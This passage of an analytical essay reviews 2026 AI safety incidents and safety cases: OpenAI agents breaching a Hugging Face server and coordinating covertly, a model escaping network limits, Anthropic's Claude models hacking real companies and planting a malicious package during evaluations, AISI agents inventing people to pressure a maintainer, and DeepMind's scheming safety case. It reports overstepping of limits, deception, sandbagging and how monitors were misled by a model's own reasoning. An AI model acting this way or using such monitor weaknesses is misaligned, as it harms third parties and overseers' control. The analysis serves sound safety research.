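The response on 5 July is harder to classify because OpenAI took the problem seriously and did substantial work on it, but treated it mainly as a security flaw in one server. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, although the June responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The repair then seems to have given OpenAI enough confidence to restart. This was probably the clearest case of false assurance in the incident, because the staff had fixed real faults while the agents were still looking for a way out.

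*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI says in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report says only that they "could have". OpenAI thus admits a mistake in the summary but leaves open in the technical report whether the staff acted reasonably on what they knew.

### The evidence on haste

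Neither OpenAI nor METR mentions a deadline for the evaluation. The main model was a research prototype with no planned release, so a launch date, the most obvious source of pressure, did not directly apply to it.

The timing still suggests that OpenAI hurried. It restarted its evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal server, and one day after bringing the replacement online. Some evidence also suggests that it valued speed. OpenAI says its original controls balanced security against usefulness, and that the strict controls it imposed after the breach came "at the cost of research velocity". But this does not show that anyone pressured the on-call staff to keep the evaluation running, or cut short a test of the repair.

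OpenAI has not said who approved the restart, what evidence they saw, what a longer stop would have delayed, or why the late-May observation did not reach the people who handled the July response. These facts would help to settle the question. In August OpenAI was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

### The August plan

OpenAI's plan, published on 26 August, covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response. OpenAI said it was putting high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that a single fault could not let agents escape. It began requiring reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol was trained or evaluated with tools. For Astra-class models, it required them for all other tool use too.

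OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full time, the pause comes about an hour after detection. That would have been fast enough in July, because the agents were online for about three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face. But the targets apply only after a monitor detects something, so they don't help when a monitor fails silently.

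On 27 June the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule for severe alerts, it would have stopped unless they could show that nothing was wrong, which is much harder to do in half an hour. OpenAI also planned to define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may stop or restart a run. It was working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

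These rules will be hard to afford if false alarms are common, because each one could interrupt expensive training. Staff would then have a reason to make the monitors less sensitive or classify fewer alerts as severe. OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate with the plan.

### The first public test, on 20 September

Less than four weeks later, a model in training was supposed to find a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It first asked about the capital of France, got the right answer, and then sent 18 more questions. In four of these, it asked for ways to get further access to the web.

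The monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing the alert three minutes later, within the 30 minutes OpenAI allowed for notifying staff. But the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI expected. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's report, says this caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert counted as severe, that was five times as long as the August rule allowed for ruling out a false alarm.

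The automatic stop may even have made the human response worse. A reviewer who expects the system to halt dangerous runs could reasonably take the lack of a halt as a sign that a run is not dangerous. Without an automatic stop, the reviewer would have known that it was up to them to decide whether to stop the run.

OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the July breach had already given OpenAI a strong reason to doubt it. The second was true, but detection does not contain a model unless somebody stops the run. A stronger safety case would also have included evidence that an alert would stop the run, such as a drill in which staff triggered a harmless alert and timed the shutdown.

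The harm was far smaller than in July, and OpenAI's eventual response was much stronger. It abandoned training that model, even though its reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI added blocking controls and restricted the kind of network request the agent had used. According to Business Standard, the new controls work at two independent layers. The August plan had already promised two layers of isolation, so either those layers were not yet in place for this work or they shared the same gap.

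### A later case that OpenAI classified differently

In September OpenAI also discussed its models' activity involving a wiki. According to SiliconANGLE, the company had seen this as another example of misalignment that it had already documented, but had put the Hugging Face breach through its normal security process and disclosed it publicly the next day. OpenAI said it was still notifying others whom its models had affected less significantly. It acknowledged that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, evaluation or use.

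Who hears about a problem can depend on how it is categorised. A security team may treat agents' messages to one another as a research curiosity, and a research team may leave the flaw that lets them communicate for security staff to handle. To address this, OpenAI's August plan is to send both kinds of alert to both teams. These internal alerts would not by themselves notify an outside organisation that one of OpenAI's models had been on its systems.

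## Anthropic's 2026 security incidents: what its audits and monitors missed

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. On 23 July its staff began searching 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which a Claude model might have reached the internet, and by the next day they had found three incidents. In each, a model meant to attack a made-up company had broken into a real one.

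The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that they ran in environments from Irregular, an outside testing company. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but in fact it did. In September Anthropic published a longer alignment assessment, which added a fourth incident.

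| Model | What went wrong in the test | What the model did on the internet | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | The model accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Took over an outside machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information | The model used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model could not find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
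| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the test mentioned a Python package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

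Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed at the time, and neither did the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July.

### An assumption that nobody tested

Anthropic blames the open connection on a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. It does not say who was supposed to make sure the environment was sealed. Presumably each company thought the other had done so, much as each reviewer of the Boeing 787 battery relied on somebody else's approval.

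Someone could have checked for internet access in minutes by trying to open a public website from inside the test. They would have needed to try this from every machine, because the research model got online through its target machines and a check from its starting point alone might have missed the connection.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its monitoring covered staff's use of coding agents but mostly left out evaluations, especially those in outside environments. For these, the company generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs were involved in the first three incidents, so a random 5% sample would have had about a one-in-four chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.95⁶).

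Anthropic mentions no deadline for these evaluations. The January run tested an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose evaluation software staff repaired under time pressure, but no evidence shows that this pressure led to the open connection. There is better evidence of haste in training. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and in April it froze changes to them for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or tasks a model could cheat on. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the faults it failed to remove contributed to the models' behaviour in the incidents.

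The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a different mistake. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, in which AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent submitted harmful code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

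AISI knew about the internet access and had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, but by its own account it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, its general security monitoring detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor and raised the alarm. Staff ended all the runs within an hour.

### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

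In its July report, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told that they were in a simulation and had described their environment as one. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it identified its target as real.

In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements about them. It explained that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis and led it to use an AI-driven search of the transcripts. That search missed the January incident, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

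Anthropic had good reason to warn the victims quickly, before the analysis was finished, but it could have done so and left the question of the models' motives open.

The longer analysis made the simulation explanation much less convincing. Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the original had seen during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

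The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. It dropped the original plan only when a line of output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic calls the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

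The research model's good behaviour was not reliable. When Anthropic replayed the decision to stop, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

### What the pre-release audits could detect

Anthropic audits its models before release with an internal version of Petri, its tool for testing models in simulated situations. It now says this auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits had found milder forms of both faults, but they had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits.

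Anthropic has since made three scenarios a standard part of its audits. The first is a misconfigured capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%.

The second scenario gives models ordinary software work that they cannot complete without probing the limits of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. (Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the worst model here, but its chart shows the older Sonnet 4.6 at 70%.) The third scenario is a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit faulty scoring did so in 38% of runs.

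At a rate of 82% per run, three runs of the right scenario in the old audits would have exposed the problem more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.18³). Anthropic's auditing software was therefore probably sensitive enough but lacked the right scenario. Running the old scenarios for another month might have produced only more clean results.

These rates do not measure how often the models would cause harm in real use. The auditing agent tries to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often models are given impossible tasks with unclear limits in real work. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in the first scenario, its output had also correctly described the situation as simulated.

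The audits' weakness had already affected one decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first had some training on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where only accepting failure was rewarded, and the second had none. The second scored slightly worse in the alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

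Anthropic now thinks removing that training was a mistake that probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. In a later experiment, a version with a wider range of such training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The original evaluations had barely measured biased reasoning, so the small difference in their results was weak evidence that the two versions were equally safe.

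### Replaying the incidents past the monitors

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The offline monitor reads transcripts after the work is done, using a version of Opus 4.8 with instructions and a second filter. Auto mode checks an agent's actions before they run and can deny them. The cyber classifiers block customers' hacking requests.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
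|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have flagged the incident |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | Flagged about 50% | No figure given | Flagged nothing |
| Auto mode | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Cyber classifiers | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% | Flagged over 40% |

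The fourth system was a set of live monitors that Anthropic built in August to block attempts to leave a sandbox. Anthropic says they catch these attempts "reliably" but gives no figure.

The percentages are shares of actions or turns, so they do not directly show whether a monitor would have stopped an incident. A single flag from a cyber classifier is enough to end a session, so a 40% flag rate is far more than needed. But these classifiers, like OpenAI's, also flag the hacking that the evaluation assigns, and here they reacted to the instructions alone. Anthropic therefore does not use them in such evaluations.

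Auto mode lets the agent continue after a denial, but asks the user to step in after three in a row. If denials were independent, any three consecutive actions by Mythos 5 would have had a 29% chance of triggering this (0.66³), so a user would have heard about the attack almost at once. For the research model, the chance would have been about 1 in 2,900. Anthropic thinks the research model's attack may have looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow.

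Anthropic concludes that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. If the 1% flag rate applies to the whole run of about 1,880 actions, the monitor would still have raised about 19 flags. Anthropic does not say how many flags trigger a human review.

### When a monitor believes the model

The offline monitor failed on Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as therefore permitted. Without the reasoning, the same monitor rated the same actions as much more concerning.

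Whether an action was harmful depended on whether its target was real, and the monitor relied on the model it was supposed to be checking for that information. This failure can occur whether the model is lying or mistaken.

A statement is good evidence only if the speaker would probably say something else if it were false. At the moment when Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it failed to mention that the target might be real in about 89% of replays, although the target was real. When researchers added signs of a simulation, it failed to mention this nearly 100% of the time. A monitor that began with even odds should therefore have lowered its estimate that the target was real only slightly:

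0.5 × 0.89 / (0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not solve the problem, because the offline monitor caught the research model only because that model's reasoning identified the harm. Running the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and reviewing whatever either pass flags would probably have caught all three incidents, but it would take more computing and produce more false alarms.

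A monitor can also use facts that do not come from the model. AISI's alert depended on where data was going, so no explanation in an agent's reasoning could have prevented it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors the permitted scope of each exercise and to monitor network activity as well as the model's thinking. It also asks testers to confirm that every task has a solution, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment that may be false.

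### The audits that caught a saboteur

Six months before the July review, the same kind of audit had passed a test on models deliberately trained to be dangerous. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two harmless versions and ran a lightweight form of the company's usual audit on all five, producing about 2,100 simulated transcripts. Bowman, who does the equivalent job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were which.

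He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model.

The automated auditor did worse by itself, identifying only one of the three saboteurs in its report. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of them into a summary and average scores. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. A rushed team that read only the summary would have cleared both. But the saboteurs were harder to pick out because the harmless models in the trial misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues think the auditor would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5.

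The trial is evidence that the audit can reveal a particular danger, and Treutlein and colleagues claim little more than that. They had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and they warn that a model that recognised an audit might behave well until it was over. Even for saboteurs of this type, catching three out of three is compatible with a recall as low as 37% (0.05^(1/3), the formula used earlier for a monitor's catches).

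The saboteurs damaged ordinary programming work, which the audit already simulated, so auditors had many chances to see the sabotage. Mythos 5, by contrast, acted recklessly in pursuit of its task, without trying to harm anyone, in a situation the audits had never simulated. An auditor looking for a hostile model could have read Mythos 5's transcripts from ordinary work and found little wrong.

### Monitors tuned after the event

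Replaying real incidents tests monitors on behaviour that nobody designed as a test. When Anthropic did this, it found that its offline monitor could be misled by a model's mistaken reasoning. A trial with openly hostile models might never have shown this. However, the incidents are few, and all of them came from hacking exercises by the same testing company.

The results for the new live monitors deserve less weight than those for the older ones, because Anthropic built the new ones after it knew about the incidents. Suppose engineers try ten versions of a monitor, each of which would catch only half of future incidents. Any one version has a 12.5% chance of catching all three past incidents by luck (0.5³). The chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 74%, if their results are independent (1 − 0.875¹⁰). The engineers would then keep that version and report that it caught all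 three incidents.

A fairer test would use incidents that did not inform the monitors' design. The January run is one candidate, because Anthropic tested auto mode and the cyber classifiers only on the first three incidents and gives no separate monitor results for the fourth. AISI's transcripts are another candidate. Anthropic would also need to report how often the live monitors interrupt harmless work, because a monitor that blocks everything would pass any replay test.

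Anthropic ran all of these trials itself. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation was to last eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR's October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was a separate and much smaller job. It relied only on the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. In early November METR published another report, on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents too. METR does not appear to have published any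 findings from the incident investigation by then.

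## Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming and its outside review

Outsiders can also look for gaps in a safety argument before anything has gone wrong. In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which includes a safety case on scheming for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In April 2026 Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues published a detailed review of the safety case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

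### An argument from inability

DeepMind does not try to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro has good aims, which would be much harder. It argues that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company even if its aims were bad. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its deployment, using them and seeking out more.
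2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that stealth, or it lacks that awareness.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, and DeepMind only has to show that one of the two abilities is missing. Evidence that both are missing gives the argument some protection against error, but poor elicitation could make both sets of tests unreliable. If each finding has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong 5.5% of the time, compared with 1% if the errors are independent.

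For the first premise, DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI under similar oversight would also need exceptional stealth to do either. DeepMind labels its support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph containing neither. On situational awareness, DeepMind cites two earlier works as expert consensus. It does not mention that one of them also describes failures that need no situational awareness, such as reward hacking.

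### Sixteen evaluations, fewer independent tests

The second premise depends on five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers thought the stealth tests differed widely in value.

| Stealth test | What the model has to do | The reviewers' view |
|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Find a chance for subversion, remove the traces and avoid later detection | Strong evidence, by the standards of the set |
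| Classifier evasion | Phrase forbidden content so that an active monitor misses it | Strong evidence, by the same standards |
| Strategic rule-breaking | Pursue a covert strategy over a long task | Limited, because a model that plans badly would also fail |
| Oversight pattern | Evade oversight | Weak evidence against DeepMind's claim |
| Decision sabotage | Steer a person's decision without detection | Weak evidence against the claim, and more a test of persuasion than of stealth |

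Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the first two, which is evidence that it lacked some of the skills a schemer would use. But on decision sabotage, current models swayed people without being detected 35% to 56% of the time.

The reviewers count the eleven awareness tests as about three distinct tests, much as Kohli's nine AI judges amounted to two effective votes. In nine of the eleven, the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task unless it changes a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. A model could also fail all eleven because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it knows a good deal about its situation.

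The reviewers weighed these results by asking how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without dangerous stealth fails the tests 95% of the time. If a model with dangerous stealth would fail only 5% of the time, someone who was 50% confident that the model lacks the ability should be 95% confident after seeing it fail. If the tests are so narrow that a dangerous model would fail 60% of the time, the same failure should raise that confidence only to 61%.

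The reviewers gave no such numbers because they thought any they chose would be too subjective. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot reliably do these particular tasks, and weakly support the claim that it lacks the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use.

A model aware enough to scheme would also have a reason to fail tests of that awareness on purpose (sandbagging), so a harmless model and a successful schemer might both fail. DeepMind acknowledges this possibility, but the reviewers found no measures against it and no argument for ruling it out.

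They also point out that engineers may require a failure probability of around one in a billion when a failure could cause severe harm. By the 3/N rule, supporting that figure through testing alone would take three billion trials without a failure. DeepMind's claim is less precise. Its abstract calls the model "almost certainly incapable" of this kind of harm, but sixteen tests of behaviour are too few to support even that.

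### How the reviewers worked

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases. One of its six members, Robin Bloomfield, developed the method with John Rushby. After writing a case, its authors search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. The case is complete when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion.

Gohar and colleagues give the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. Whoever makes the claim could answer with measurements from that height, or narrow the claim to low flights. If some doubt remains, they have to assess the risk and somebody has to accept it. People who raise a defeater also have to give reasons, since nobody can properly answer a challenge without them.

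Barrett's team tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter authors' confirmation bias about their own work. This is a sensible precaution, but people looking for faults may also exaggerate them. The reviewers also counted departures from their preferred format as faults, although flaws in presentation, such as a badly drawn diagram, do not make a model more dangerous. The most important findings are those that would change what a reader could conclude about Gemini.

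### What the case left open

DeepMind never specifies how much harm counts as severe. In another 2025 paper, it described severe harm as enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore had to set their own threshold, which was losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The threshold affects whether the first premise is true, because ordinary oversight may well stop an employee from taking over a company but fail to stop one from causing a billion-dollar loss.

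The deployment is almost as vague. The main claim concerns "AI model X in deployment Y", and DeepMind describes the deployment only as internal. "Internal" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search and Android. It is also unclear whether "the model" includes its scaffold, memory and tools.

The reviewers sketched a deployed system with eleven components and concluded that the evaluations had mainly tested one, the language model. The other components could supply some of what the model lacks. For example, a prompt may describe the company's systems to the model, and a scaffold may combine steps that each look innocent. This seems the most serious gap, because a model could fail every awareness test and then receive the missing information in its instructions.

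The reviewers also found that the safety case does not properly define how long it remains valid. DeepMind says it should hold for immediate successors within four months, but does not say what change in a model would end it sooner. That informal limit passed in September 2025, about seven months before the review appeared. Meanwhile, DeepMind was trying to improve planning and other skills that make a model both more useful and better at scheming.

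The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already raised. It had warned, for instance, that its human comparison scores were few and noisy, that better scaffolds might raise the model's results, and that a company might save money by overseeing AI less strictly than it oversees people. This differs greatly from the Nimrod safety case, which concealed how many hazards remained open. But DeepMind did not estimate how much risk its own doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable. It said only that the case would still hold in the near future.

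Finally, DeepMind did not explain how confident it was in each part of the argument or which part it thought weakest. The phrase "almost certainly" does express confidence, but the main claim in the diagram omits it and says the model "could not" cause severe harm. The diagram also omits the restriction to scheming, so it appears to cover harm by other routes that the paper never examines. A manager who saw only the diagram would get far more assurance than the paper supports.

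### Accidents as evidence about sabotage

The reviewers cited two accidents to challenge the idea that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, although the article they cite gives its figure as a possible maximum. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, which is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike accident clearly fits their definition.

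DeepMind's wording of the oversight claim does not mention intent, so one severe accident is enough to refute it. The argument about scheming needs a narrower claim, that somebody who wants to cause severe harm must be exceptionally stealthy to succeed. Accidents are weaker evidence against this narrower claim. CrowdStrike's update shows that a disastrous change could get through, but not that an employee could have known in advance which change would be disastrous. Companies release enormous numbers of updates, and very few cause disasters.

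Unlike someone who causes damage by accident, though, a saboteur can search for a damaging change and prepare an innocent explanation for it. The deception has to last only until the change goes live, since the damage would be done even if colleagues found the culprit within an hour. This takes some stealth, but probably much less than working secretly against an employer for months.

The accidents therefore weaken DeepMind's claim that a schemer needs *top human-level* stealth, though it plausibly still needs some. This also affects the second premise, because if moderate stealth is enough, it is much less reassuring that Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short of the most skilled humans, and the decision sabotage results become more worrying.

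The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank where a trader hid huge unauthorised bets, but give no details. That case would have been a closer comparison because the trader acted deliberately, although his concealment also suggests that stealth was useful to him.

Better evidence came three months after the review. The reviewers had described routes to harm for which stealth and awareness would help but weren't necessary. In one, staff accidentally leave a test environment open to the internet, and an agent steals credentials and establishes itself outside the company's control. Anthropic's incidents began in tests left open to the internet. The reviewers had also warned that copies of a model might coordinate through shared resources, and the agents behind the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 did so.

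These were newer models from other developers, and nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion. Still, the agents needed little stealth, because hardly anyone was watching them. DeepMind's first premise assumes that the oversight works, which somebody would have to check for an actual deployment.

### Three months of part-time work

Barrett and colleagues praise the clarity of DeepMind's argument, call the evaluations thoughtful and commend the company for publishing them. They regard the gaps in the case as typical of the field. They could not tell whether the case had influenced a release. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but DeepMind describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be unfair to research. If no decision depended on the case, its gaps did little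 damage.

They also do not suggest that DeepMind hurried. Some of the missing parts, such as a definition of severe harm, would have taken little time to write, so DeepMind might have left them out even with a later deadline.

Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. This allowed a single round of criticism. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the work began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the two sides did not exchange arguments in between. The reviewers had less contact with DeepMind than METR had with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports.

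The review team found many of the problems much sooner than the total suggests. Each member began by reading the case alone and writing down doubts, and together these notes contained many of the later findings. Members with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more. The team says that with closer contact with DeepMind, it could have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing material. Instead it spent time reconstructing a list of hazards, a description of the system and other material that DeepMind may already have had.

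An experienced team can therefore probably reject an incomplete safety case within days. Approving a safety case takes longer, because the reviewers have to check every important step and then check the fixes for any flaws they found.

Three months is nearly twice the seven weeks or so that a leading model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. The same six people could have done the job in under three weeks if they had worked full-time. That could fit before a release if the case were finished in time and one round were enough. But OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, only about a month after GPT-6 Astra. When it cancelled the release because the model was too deceptive and exceeded its permissions, the blogger Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the release cycle "has gotten too fast".

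### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A reviewer can examine a safety case without learning whether the person who approves the model understands it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) argues that this has become a problem. Writing a good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood their system, but companies now decide whether to approve models under time pressure, and AI can produce a coherent safety case that nobody at the company really understands.

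They propose that the decision-maker sign a statement claiming to understand enough to make the decision, and back up that claim. The decision-maker might have to defend the argument without AI help, predict how it would be affected if one piece of evidence turned out to be weak, or respond to an AI-written argument that sounds plausible but contains a logical flaw.

The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. An executive may not need to know how the cover-your-tracks test works internally, but should not rely on the result without knowing whether anybody ruled out sandbagging.

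Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They started from DeepMind's safety case and found that working through the method changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. They designed the tests of understanding but did not give them to anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests would expose an executive who had merely memorised a summary. The tests would also add work to an already rushed decision, and a busy executive might ask an AI model to draft the statement.

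### OpenAI's safety cases for training

DeepMind wrote its safety case for an existing model. The Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI reason to want a safety argument earlier, because the main model involved was still unreleased. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

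On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for this stage of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as treating safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways as they grow more capable. It invited comments and said it was still working on a framework.

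Starting a safety case before training would partly address the problem that Feakins and colleagues raise, that AI safety cases begin too late. But such a case cannot rely on the kind of evidence DeepMind used, because there is no finished model to test. It has to depend mostly on containment and monitoring, with new checks as the model develops.

OpenAI's guidelines broadly fit this. They recommend attacking the sandbox with saved versions of the model from partway through training to find its weaknesses, storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. They also say developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. Such a limit would give a safety case a measurable point at which it stops being valid, which DeepMind's safety case lacked.

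Zvi thought OpenAI's plan would be far better than current practice if fully implemented, but he was not sure it would be enough. The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, but by November OpenAI was also requiring safety reviews before staff or customers could use a model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Neither would be an outside review like the one DeepMind received, which was possible only because DeepMind had published its argument.

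OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, two days after it published the guidelines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI first had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. This is good evidence for a safety case because the agents could have found nothing, and instead they exposed real weaknesses.

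On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. Until someone does, a reviewer using Assurance 2.0 would have to list the monitoring vulnerability as an open defeater to any claim that OpenAI's monitors cover everything its agents do.

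## The Claude Mythos Preview risk report and the disclosure of untested assumptions

DeepMind's outside reviewers had to work out many of the assumptions behind its safety case themselves. Anthropic stated more of its assumptions in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report it published on 7 April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release. Anthropic concluded that the risk of serious harm from the model's misaligned actions was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also listed several tests it had not run. Three days after publication, it corrected its description of one of the tests it had completed.

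### From six pathways to "very low"

The risk report deals with a model that uses its access inside an organisation to make a later disaster more likely. It leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Since only a few customers had Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered only its use within the company, and described six ways in which the model could do lasting damage there:

- doing deliberately poor work across safety research
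- sabotaging a few important safety experiments
- hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit
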